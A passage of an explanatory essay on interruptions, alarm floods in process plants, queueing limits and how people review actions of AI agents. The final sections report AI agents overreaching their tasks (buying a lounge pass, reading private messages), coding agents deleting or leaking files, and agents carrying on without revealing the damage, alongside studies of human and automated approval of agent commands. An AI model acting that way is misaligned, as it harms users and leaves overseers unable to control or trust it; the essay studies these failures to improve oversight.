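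Hospital nurses also work through sequences of steps, with more at stake. For *Association of interruptions with increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues observed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave medication 4,271 times, then compared their observations with the patients' charts. According to Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010), interruptions occurred in 53% of these administrations. The rate of clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, rose from 25.3% without interruptions to 38.9% with three, and the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less prone to clinical errors than others.

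Westbrook and colleagues only observed, so they can't be sure that the interruptions caused the extra errors. A complicated prescription, for example, takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more room for mistakes. They describe interruptions as only one contributor, and a ward without interruptions would still have had errors in about a quarter of drug administrations.

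### Faster work under more stress

Interruptions don't always make work slower or less accurate. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, either with questions about personnel or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

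Without interruptions, a set took 22.8 minutes. With them, it took 20.3 minutes for related questions and 20.6 for unrelated ones. These times exclude time spent answering the supervisor's questions, so people worked faster between interruptions but did not necessarily finish earlier. They made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. They reported more frustration and time pressure, and their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Each set lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could keep up this pace all day.

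The email and UNRAVEL results are compatible. A half-written reply stays on the screen and shows where to continue, and each email stands alone, so people had little to lose track of. The errors Mark and colleagues counted were mostly slips such as typos and misspelled names, and mistakes within a step didn't increase in the UNRAVEL task either. A programmer halfway through a change to five files is probably more like the UNRAVEL students, unless a list on the screen shows which files are done.

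In the email experiment, questions related to the task were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, although office workers in Mark's earlier field research had described interruptions about their current project as helpful. An agent's question about the code a programmer is working on may therefore feel less disruptive than it is.

### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

Articles about distraction often claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarises a Forbes article, gives this as the time it takes "to fully regain focus". The number comes from field research, not the email experiment. Gloria Mark's group shadowed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did. In Gallup's interview *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, Mark explained that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted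 work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

The 23 minutes is how long people stayed away from a task, and they spent most of that time on other work. *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reports that they worked on an average of 1.92 other projects before returning. People typically spent about ten and a half minutes on a project before switching, so those other projects could account for about 20 of the 23 minutes. The 23-minute figure also covers interruptions people initiated themselves, which made up 44% of all interruptions.

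An earlier analysis by Mark's group had found an average absence of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of nearly 55 minutes. A spread that wide suggests a few very long absences pulled the average up. A press passage quoted by Poynter (2005) gave the figure as 25 minutes "to return to that task", close to what the researchers had measured. Later versions described it as the time needed to regain focus, which made the resumption lag seem many times longer than anyone had shown.

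### Four ways to time an interruption

If a request is worth making at all, somebody still has to decide when it should reach the person. In 2002 Daniel McFarlane compared four methods, which would work like this for an agent's question:

| Method | What sets the moment | An agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The system, as soon as it needs an answer | A window opens over the programmer's work |
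| Negotiated | The person, after a notice | An icon shows that a question is waiting |
| Mediated | A go-between program that estimates how busy the person is | The program holds the question until the programmer seems free |
| Scheduled | A timetable agreed in advance | Questions appear at noon and at five |

McFarlane tested the methods on people who were playing a demanding computer game and also had a second task. No method was best at everything. People played well when they could negotiate interruptions, but they sometimes put off the second task. When they were interrupted immediately, they did the second task promptly but played somewhat worse.

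An immediate alert makes sense when harm continues until somebody acts, as when a patient's heart has stopped. Negotiation is safer when an agent has paused for approval, because the risky action can't go ahead in the meantime. However, a busy programmer may forget the icon and leave the agent waiting for hours.

### Breaks between subtasks

According to the memory-for-goals theory, breaks between subtasks should be good moments for a mediating program to interrupt, because someone who has just finished a piece of work has fewer unfinished goals to keep active. People also look for such breaks themselves. Trafton and colleagues cite evidence that office workers tend to reach a stopping point before they attend to an interruption. Mark told Gallup that people in neighbouring cubicles listen for a break in a colleague's work and then all rush over at once. These neighbours worked for longer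 stretches before switching, although they had more interruptions overall.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of an AI assistant, each tried by 18 programmers. One only responded to requests, another also offered help without being asked, and the third did the same while showing with a cursor where it was working. The programmers needed about 19 seconds to take in a response from either proactive version, compared with 34.5 seconds for the request-only version. But they rated the proactive versions as much more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.6 without the cursor and 3.8 with it, compared with 1.6 for the request-only version. The cursor may have reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

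The assistant's offers of help mostly worked best at boundaries in the work. Programmers engaged with about two-thirds of the offers that came just after they ran their program. They ignored about half of those that came after each completed block of code, because these were too frequent and often contained nothing useful. Offers made during pauses in typing worked badly. Programmers who had stopped typing were often thinking hard about a problem, although Pu and colleagues had treated a pause as a sign of low mental workload.

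*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a field study of professional developers, whose AI assistant made 229 offers to improve their code over five working days. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that followed a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They engaged with only 31% of those made after they had turned down an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One developer said that these felt "like advertisement".

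Timing is only one possible reason for that gap. Developers might welcome an offer to review finished work more than a second attempt at something they have just rejected, regardless of timing. The number of active users also fell from 18 to 8 over the five days. If the most annoyed developers left first, the later results would look better than they should.

Developers in the same study took 45 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion in a chat that the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in a chat they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency. But they timed only responses in which developers accepted or copied the code, and 27% of participants considered the suggestions reliable. A quick decision may mean that the request was easy to understand, or that the person didn't read it. Neither study measured whether good timing improves people's judgement,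 and judgement matters more for an approval request than for an optional suggestion.

### Deadlines and batches

A system that waits for a break in someone's work may never get one. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft addressed this in 2005 with bounded deferral. The system holds a message while the person is busy and delivers it when they are free or when a deadline passes, whichever comes first. With a ten-minute limit, an agent's question would appear after six minutes if the programmer committed their code then, and after ten minutes if they were still busy.

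The time limit can depend on how urgent the message is. A question that holds up an entire project might wait at most two minutes, while one about the wording of a comment might wait all afternoon. The method also needs a reliable sign that someone is free, which is hard to get, as the trouble with idle programmers shows. A commit is a better sign than a pause, but some programmers commit only once or twice a day, so most of their messages would wait until the time limit.

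Scheduled delivery avoids the need to guess when to interrupt someone. Fitz and colleagues tested it in 2019 in a two-week trial with 237 smartphone users. Some continued to receive notifications as they came, some received them in batches, and some received none. People who got three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those with ordinary notifications. People who got none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

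These results are self-reported, and participants knew which kind of delivery they had. But the contrast with the group that received nothing suggests that predictable delivery matters because people can stop wondering what they have missed. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) raise the same concern about switching notifications off, since users then have to make the effort to check for themselves. A programmer who doesn't know when an agent's questions will arrive may keep interrupting their own work to check for them.

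### Twelve questions in a day

An agent's question often holds up work until it is answered, unlike most phone notifications. In an invented example, a programmer has twelve agents working on separate tasks, and each agent stops once during the day to ask a question. The questions come 40 minutes apart and take half a minute each to answer. After each interruption, the programmer takes two minutes to get back to other work.

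Asked one at a time, the twelve questions take 30 minutes of the programmer's time, six for answering and 24 for returning to work. Asked in two batches of six, they take only ten minutes because the programmer returns to work only twice. But the first question in each batch waits 200 minutes for the sixth, the second waits 160, and so on, so the twelve tasks are stalled for a combined 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.

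Batching therefore saves 20 minutes of the programmer's time at the price of 1,200 minutes of waiting. It is worthwhile if a minute of waiting costs less than a sixtieth of a minute of the programmer's time. The answer depends heavily on how long each return takes:

| Time to return after an interruption | Programmer's time saved by batching | Batching pays if a minute of waiting costs less than |
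|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1/720 of a programmer's minute |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 1/60 |
| 23 minutes 15 seconds | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1/5 |

A manager who mistook the "23 minutes" for a resumption lag would batch almost everything. Laboratory lags of a few seconds would favour asking at once, but they were measured on simpler tasks than programming and don't account for errors or stress. If each interruption raised the chance of a misplaced step by four percentage points, as the longer ones did in the UNRAVEL task, twelve interruptions a day would cause an extra mistake about every two days, and two a day would cause one about every twelve days.

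Bounded deferral could do better than either plan. Suppose each question waits for the next commit, which comes after ten minutes on average and always before the deadline, and returning to work after an interruption at that point takes only half a minute. The programmer then spends 12 minutes in all instead of the original 30. This keeps most of the time saved by batching, while the tasks wait for a total of 120 minutes instead of 1,200. But if returning to work took as long after a commit as at any other moment, the programmer would save no time.

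The example only works because the questions come from separate tasks. A single agent that stops at every question can't ask the second until someone has answered the first, so with two deliveries a day it would get through two questions. Batching is practical only if the agent continues with other parts of the job while it waits, or asks its foreseeable questions at the start.

Leaving an agent idle does little harm in itself, so the harm from a delay depends mostly on who is waiting for the result. Questions about a report due next week can wait for the afternoon batch. If the agent is repairing a website that customers can't reach, even a ten-minute wait for a commit is probably too long.

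## What happens when alarms outnumber what a person can handle

Operators in the control room of a refinery or power station sometimes receive alarms faster than they can read them, which engineers call an alarm flood. A programmer can batch an agent's questions and still answer them all by evening, but these operators fall behind while the process keeps running. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, defines a flood as an alarm rate too high for the operator to manage effectively, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

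OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that several hundred alarms in the ten minutes after an upset are quite common, and that peaks of one a second are not unusual. Operators then give up on the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators had to deal with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. Investigators there once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

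People who ignore a single unreliable alarm have often learned that it is probably false. When alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them, operators can't use them even if most of them are true, so a more accurate detector would do little to help.

### How one fault sets off a hundred alarms

Machines in a plant depend on one another, so a fault in one soon disturbs the others, and each disturbance can trigger its own alarms. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began this way on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Without water there would soon be no steam, so the safety system shut down the turbine and the electric generator within two seconds. The steam generators also carried heat away from the reactor, so when their water supply stopped, the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, the pressure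 rose, and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically.

An alarm about any of these changes would have been correct, but the changes all followed from the same failure. A shutdown also adds alarms, because designers usually set alarm limits for normal operation. For instance, when a pump has stopped, the operator learns nothing new from a low-flow alarm on its pipe.

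The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The relief valve had stuck open, but a light showed only that the power to open it was off, and the operators assumed that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core was badly damaged. Alarms were only part of the problem. Training had taught the operators to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling when they should have left it running.

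### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. About five hours later, there was an explosion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, investigated.

During the disturbance, a valve at the outlet of one vessel stuck closed. The control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel overfilled, and the excess went into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum meant to catch liquid there also overfilled, partly because the company had modified the drum's pumps without assessing the possible consequences. Liquid then entered a corroded gas pipe,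 which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The priorities did little to help them choose among these, because the system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority. The screens also gave no proper overview of the process. If the operators could have easily compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out, they might have realised that it was filling up.

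Alarm overload was one of several causes. HSE also criticised poor maintenance and the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of noticing that other readings contradicted the misleading signal, though they would not have freed the valve or corrected the signal itself.

### What the alarm standards require

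Three documents now guide alarm design in the process industries. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites. The American standard is ISA-18.2, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard is IEC 62682, now in its second edition. That edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), adopts changes from the 2016 American text.

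An alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Siemens' *Alarm management* (2021) concludes that an alarm should not exist if nothing unacceptable would happen without a response. HSE adds that each alarm needs a defined response and must come early enough for the operator to carry it out. A message that a pump has started as planned requires no response, so it belongs in a log. A warning 30 seconds before a tank overflows comes too late if closing the inlet takes two minutes.

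The standards also suggest how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's summary, which predates the latest EEMUA edition, includes these benchmarks:

| Measure for each operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
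| Alarms that have stayed active for about a day or more | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An average alarm rate can hide floods. Seventy-two alarms in a 12-hour shift meet the target for the average, even if 60 of them come within ten minutes. The Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets, when they would be most useful.

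About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, but at Milford Haven 87% were high priority. A high-priority share well above 5% means that either the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, these benchmarks come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them. They are not measured limits of human attention. The paper gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Plants can use the figures as a starting point, but an operator whose alarm rate stays within them could still miss something important.

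### Deciding which alarms to keep

In alarm rationalisation, a company reviews its alarms to decide which to keep and how each one should work. The Safety Centre recommends using a facilitator and a team of experts from several disciplines, and says operators' opinions are important.

The team first asks what would happen if nobody responded to the alarm, and what the operator should do to prevent that. Here the tank would overflow, and the operator should close the inlet valve. If another alarm already prompts the same action in time, the team can probably remove one of them.

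The team then chooses the level at which the alarm sounds. Suppose the tank overflows at 100%, the level rises by at most two percentage points a minute, and the operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close the valve. The alarm must sound by 90%, and the team might choose 85% to leave a margin. But if the tank often stands at 86% in normal use, the alarm will sound needlessly, and the team will have to change how the plant uses the tank or find a way to respond faster.

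Priority depends on how much harm the overflow would do and how soon, so an alarm on a petrol tank needs a higher priority than one on a water tank. The team also decides whether the alarm needs special testing or training, and records its reasons so that a later engineer doesn't undo the decision by accident. Before making changes, the team can test them on the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have remained.

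Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a system that averaged one alarm a minute, where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity. Eliminating those nine would cut the average from ten alarms every ten minutes to 1.5. It might not reduce alarm floods much, though, because the alarms that repeat on an ordinary day aren't necessarily the ones that go off together in an emergency.

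In 2014, Whalen and colleagues reported that a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible alarms by 89% after applying much the same test as the process industries. Many of the unit's heart-rate alarms had sounded briefly and then reset themselves. Staff widened the default limits and made the remaining alarms sound until a nurse responded. The unit reported no harm from missed events, but such harm is rare, and a short trial on one unit could easily miss a small increase.

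Removing alarms can also remove information. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. Operators may have used minor alarms to follow the process, so once those alarms are gone, the screens have to show the same information in some other way.

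### Quieter alarms and what they can hide

Engineers can also keep an alarm but make it sound less often. Waves in the tank might carry the measured level back and forth across 85% dozens of times an hour, and a simple alarm would sound each time, which engineers call chattering. A deadband of three points would keep the alarm active until the level falls to 82%, so the waves would trigger it only once. But if the level settles at 83% and later rises towards an overflow, the alarm will still be active and won't sound again.

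With an on-delay, the alarm sounds only after the level has stayed above 85% for a set time, such as 20 seconds. This removes brief alarms but leaves the operator less time to respond. In 20 seconds the tank level would rise by less than one percentage point, but a gas pressure might become dangerous. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the level returns to normal, which merges repeated alarms into one. It doesn't delay the first warning, but it can hide a second event that follows closely.

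Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm temporarily, for example while a technician repairs a faulty sensor. Staff may miss a real problem in the meantime, but a time limit brings the alarm back even if everyone has forgotten it. The IEC's standard also covers records of shelved alarms and reviews at shift changes.

State-based suppression turns alarms on and off according to what the plant is doing. A low-flow alarm might be active only while its pump is running. This could remove many of the redundant alarms in a flood that are caused by a shutdown. But it requires the control system to have accurate information about the plant's state. At Milford Haven the control system showed a closed valve as open, and a suppression rule that relied on that signal might have hidden the alarms that contradicted it.

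The Norwegian guideline *Principles for alarm systems design* recommends selecting "key alarms" and presenting them so that operators can use them even when overloaded. The selection must include all important safety alarms. This keeps operators from missing a vital alarm among the others, provided that the selection stays small.

### Why waiting times climb

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why people fall behind even when they have enough time for all their work. It treats the person as a server who handles one request at a time. The server's utilisation is the share of the time they are busy:

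utilisation = requests per minute × average minutes per request

In the agent example, 1,000 requests a day at half a minute each would completely fill a working day of 500 minutes, so utilisation would be 100%. Below 100%, a standard formula gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request:

average wait = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution). It gives these long-run averages for the agent's reviewer:

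| Requests in a 500-minute day | Utilisation | Average wait | Average time to recover from a burst of 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 800 | 80% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 900 | 90% | 4 minutes 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 950 | 95% | 9 minutes 30 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Going from 900 requests to 950 adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. The last column shows why. A burst of 20 requests contains ten minutes of work, which the reviewer has to fit in between new requests. At 50% utilisation, 30 seconds of each minute are free for this, but at 95% only three are. Idle time in the morning can't be used for requests that arrive in the afternoon.

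Alarm floods are worse than the table suggests because one fault produces many alarms at once. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, each operator had 4.8 seconds per alarm if they shared the alarms equally. If an operator needed ten seconds to read and understand one, utilisation was over 200%, and the backlog would have grown throughout the flood.

The Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm every ten minutes by saying that an operator takes about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. If that kept the operator busy for the full ten minutes, utilisation would be 100% by the same arithmetic, and alarms would pile up. The target presumably works because the operator can do other things while the process responds.

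People also differ from ideal servers because they can shorten the queue by reading less. A reviewer who spends five seconds instead of 30 on each of an agent's 1,000 requests finishes in 83 minutes, but probably catches fewer harmful actions. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see an improvement and miss any drop in detection.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots use similar reasoning to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to give it new instructions. The formula is:

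fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If an AI agent works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its fan-out is ten. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe how to measure fan-out in practice and note that it rises when robots can work longer without attention or need shorter interactions.

The formula gives an upper limit, because ten such agents could avoid waiting only if their requests never overlapped, and the person would then be busy 100% of the time. If the working and interaction times vary at random, each request waits about two minutes on average, and the ten agents do as much work as 8.3 agents that never wait. With five agents, the average wait is about half a minute.

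*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time drones spend waiting to such estimates, using a simulation in which people supervised several drones. A drone might wait while the operator solved its problem or dealt with other drones, or because the operator hadn't yet responded to a new situation. MIT course slides on the experiment describe four levels of automation, from step-by-step manual control to management by exception, in which the operator steps in only when something needs correcting.

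Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even under management by exception, which should reduce the other waits, the prediction fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to a person predicted to supervise ten agents, that person could supervise about three in the first case and six in the second.

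Cummings and Guerlain looked for the point of overload in a 2007 experiment with 42 US Navy personnel. Participants monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. Those with 16 performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. The experiment tested only three workloads, which is too few to locate the threshold precisely, and the threshold may differ for other kinds of work. In the example with random times, a person would reach 70% with about eight agents, fewer than the fan-out of ten.

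An agent that pauses for approval clearly signals that it needs attention, so its user may lose less time to poor awareness than a drone operator does. This advantage disappears if the agent misinterprets its task and continues without pausing. The user then has to notice the problem unprompted while answering requests from the other agents.

Extra alerts can help an overloaded person if they come at the right moment. In another drone simulation, a program tracked operators' eye movements and predicted when they were about to let a drone fly into danger. Alerting them at those moments halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts. The program could do this because the simulation had defined hazard areas, but a programmer's agents can go wrong in places nobody has marked in advance.

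## How people review the actions of AI agents

Someone whose agent is waiting for approval has time to study the request, unlike an operator in an alarm flood. Even so, most participants in an experiment with more than a thousand people approved a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran the experiment before it made automated review the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

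Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. Those figures imply this breakdown:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
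| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either a tester or the automated reviewer objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. Human review is most useful as a backup when people and the automated reviewer make different mistakes, but here the commands that the automated reviewer wrongly allowed seem to have been harder for people too.

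Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue, habituation and a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless could all produce this decline. Some of it might also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest saw the most prompts. But testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

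Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The test environment was also disposable, so testers had little reason to fear a deletion, and some may have recognised the danger and not cared. But knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

Anthropic does not report what share of harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused. Without that figure, a catch rate can mislead, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts, their d′ would be roughly 0.8, compared with 2.1 for the reviewer in the agent example. After 50 prompts it would be about 0.2, which is close to refusing at random. For the automated reviewer's d′ to be as low as 0.8, it would have to block about two-thirds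 of harmless commands, and an agent blocked that often could get little work done. The automated reviewer was therefore probably better than the testers at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, though how much useful work it blocks is unknown.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click through them by reflex, though the approval rate alone isn't enough to confirm this. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier rate of 93%.

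Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Evidently they don't approve everything the agent shows them. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and people often reject one because they would prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

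Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts, so the 97% covers only the prompts they haven't silenced. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users have either worked with prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

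Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. The results show that harmful actions get through manual approval in real work, but they can't establish that manual approval caused more harm, because users chose their own mode and someone working on a live database has more reason to keep the approval prompts on.

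### A simulated day with an assistant

People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what those tasks authorised. The overreach included trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

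Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed the actions it judged to fit the task and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

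| | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The first group did not achieve its catch rate by refusing everything, since 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead.

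The model in the second group flagged all seven overreach actions as doubtful and passed them to the participants, who approved almost half. If the system had blocked every action the model passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the user's ride to the airport. The 53.9% therefore measures people's judgement, unlike the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, which measures a model's.

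Participants who had a model screen requests for them answered eight fewer than those asked to approve every action, and spent about 12 seconds on each request rather than eight. But they didn't refuse any more of the overreach. This is a weak test of whether asking less often helps, because a session of about 11 minutes is unlikely to tire anyone, and the remaining requests were the harder ones.

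### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Users' own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action did. Yan later added participants only to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was 25 points in the original random sample. The difference between users' rules and model screening was less certain.

The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Another 16 were "never" and ten were "go ahead". Most overreach actions were therefore still sent to participants for approval, and participants approved 67% of these requests, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133.

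Some of that higher approval rate comes from who received the requests, since participants who had chosen "never" saw none of that kind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rules group let more overreach through even counting their automatic blocks. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution in itself and made people less wary later, though Yan's data can't be used to test this.

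People's general preferences also seem to be a poor guide to what they approve. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle eight hypothetical actions. Members of the rules group later received 56 requests for overreach of a kind they had said should never happen, and they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons in those cases. Both of the private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants, who did not know what would come up, chose "ask". All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

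### Why one group refused 60% and the other 14%

Oddly, people with no software background refused 60% of overreach in Yan's sessions, while Anthropic's professional testers refused 14% of clearly dangerous commands. Yan's sessions were much shorter, but that explains little of the difference, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% even at the start.

The people in the two studies had different tasks. Yan's participants only had to review actions, and Yan told them to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant. They had also just answered preference questions about optional purchases, public posts and reading private messages, all of which the assistant then attempted. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, where they answered permission prompts to get on with other work, and nobody had told them to look out for danger.

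Overreach was also common in Yan's study, at seven actions in 18, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets, as in Wolfe's baggage experiment. The requests in Yan's study were also easier to understand, because participants read plain descriptions such as "Post publicly that you're going traveling". Even a programmer may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do.

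Finally, the two studies count different things as a failure. One counts approving a dangerous command, which is a mistake almost by definition, while the other counts approving actions the user hadn't requested, such as buying a $12 travel insurance policy, which may be sensible. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind, but only 21% let it post publicly about the trip. Excluding the airport call, they refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

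Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. In the agent example, reviewers with a 60% catch rate would stop three of the five harmful actions each day, while reviewers with a 14% catch rate would stop about two every three days. A company that assumed either rate for its own reviewers could be badly wrong, because their rate will depend on what the requests contain and what else the reviewers are doing.

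### Reports of damaged files

Unclear requests cause problems outside experiments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some reports describe deleted or leaked files, and others describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request, and a few reports involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code setup.py contains. Even a fully alert user couldn't have judged that request without opening the file.

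The agent often didn't reveal the damage afterwards either. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired.

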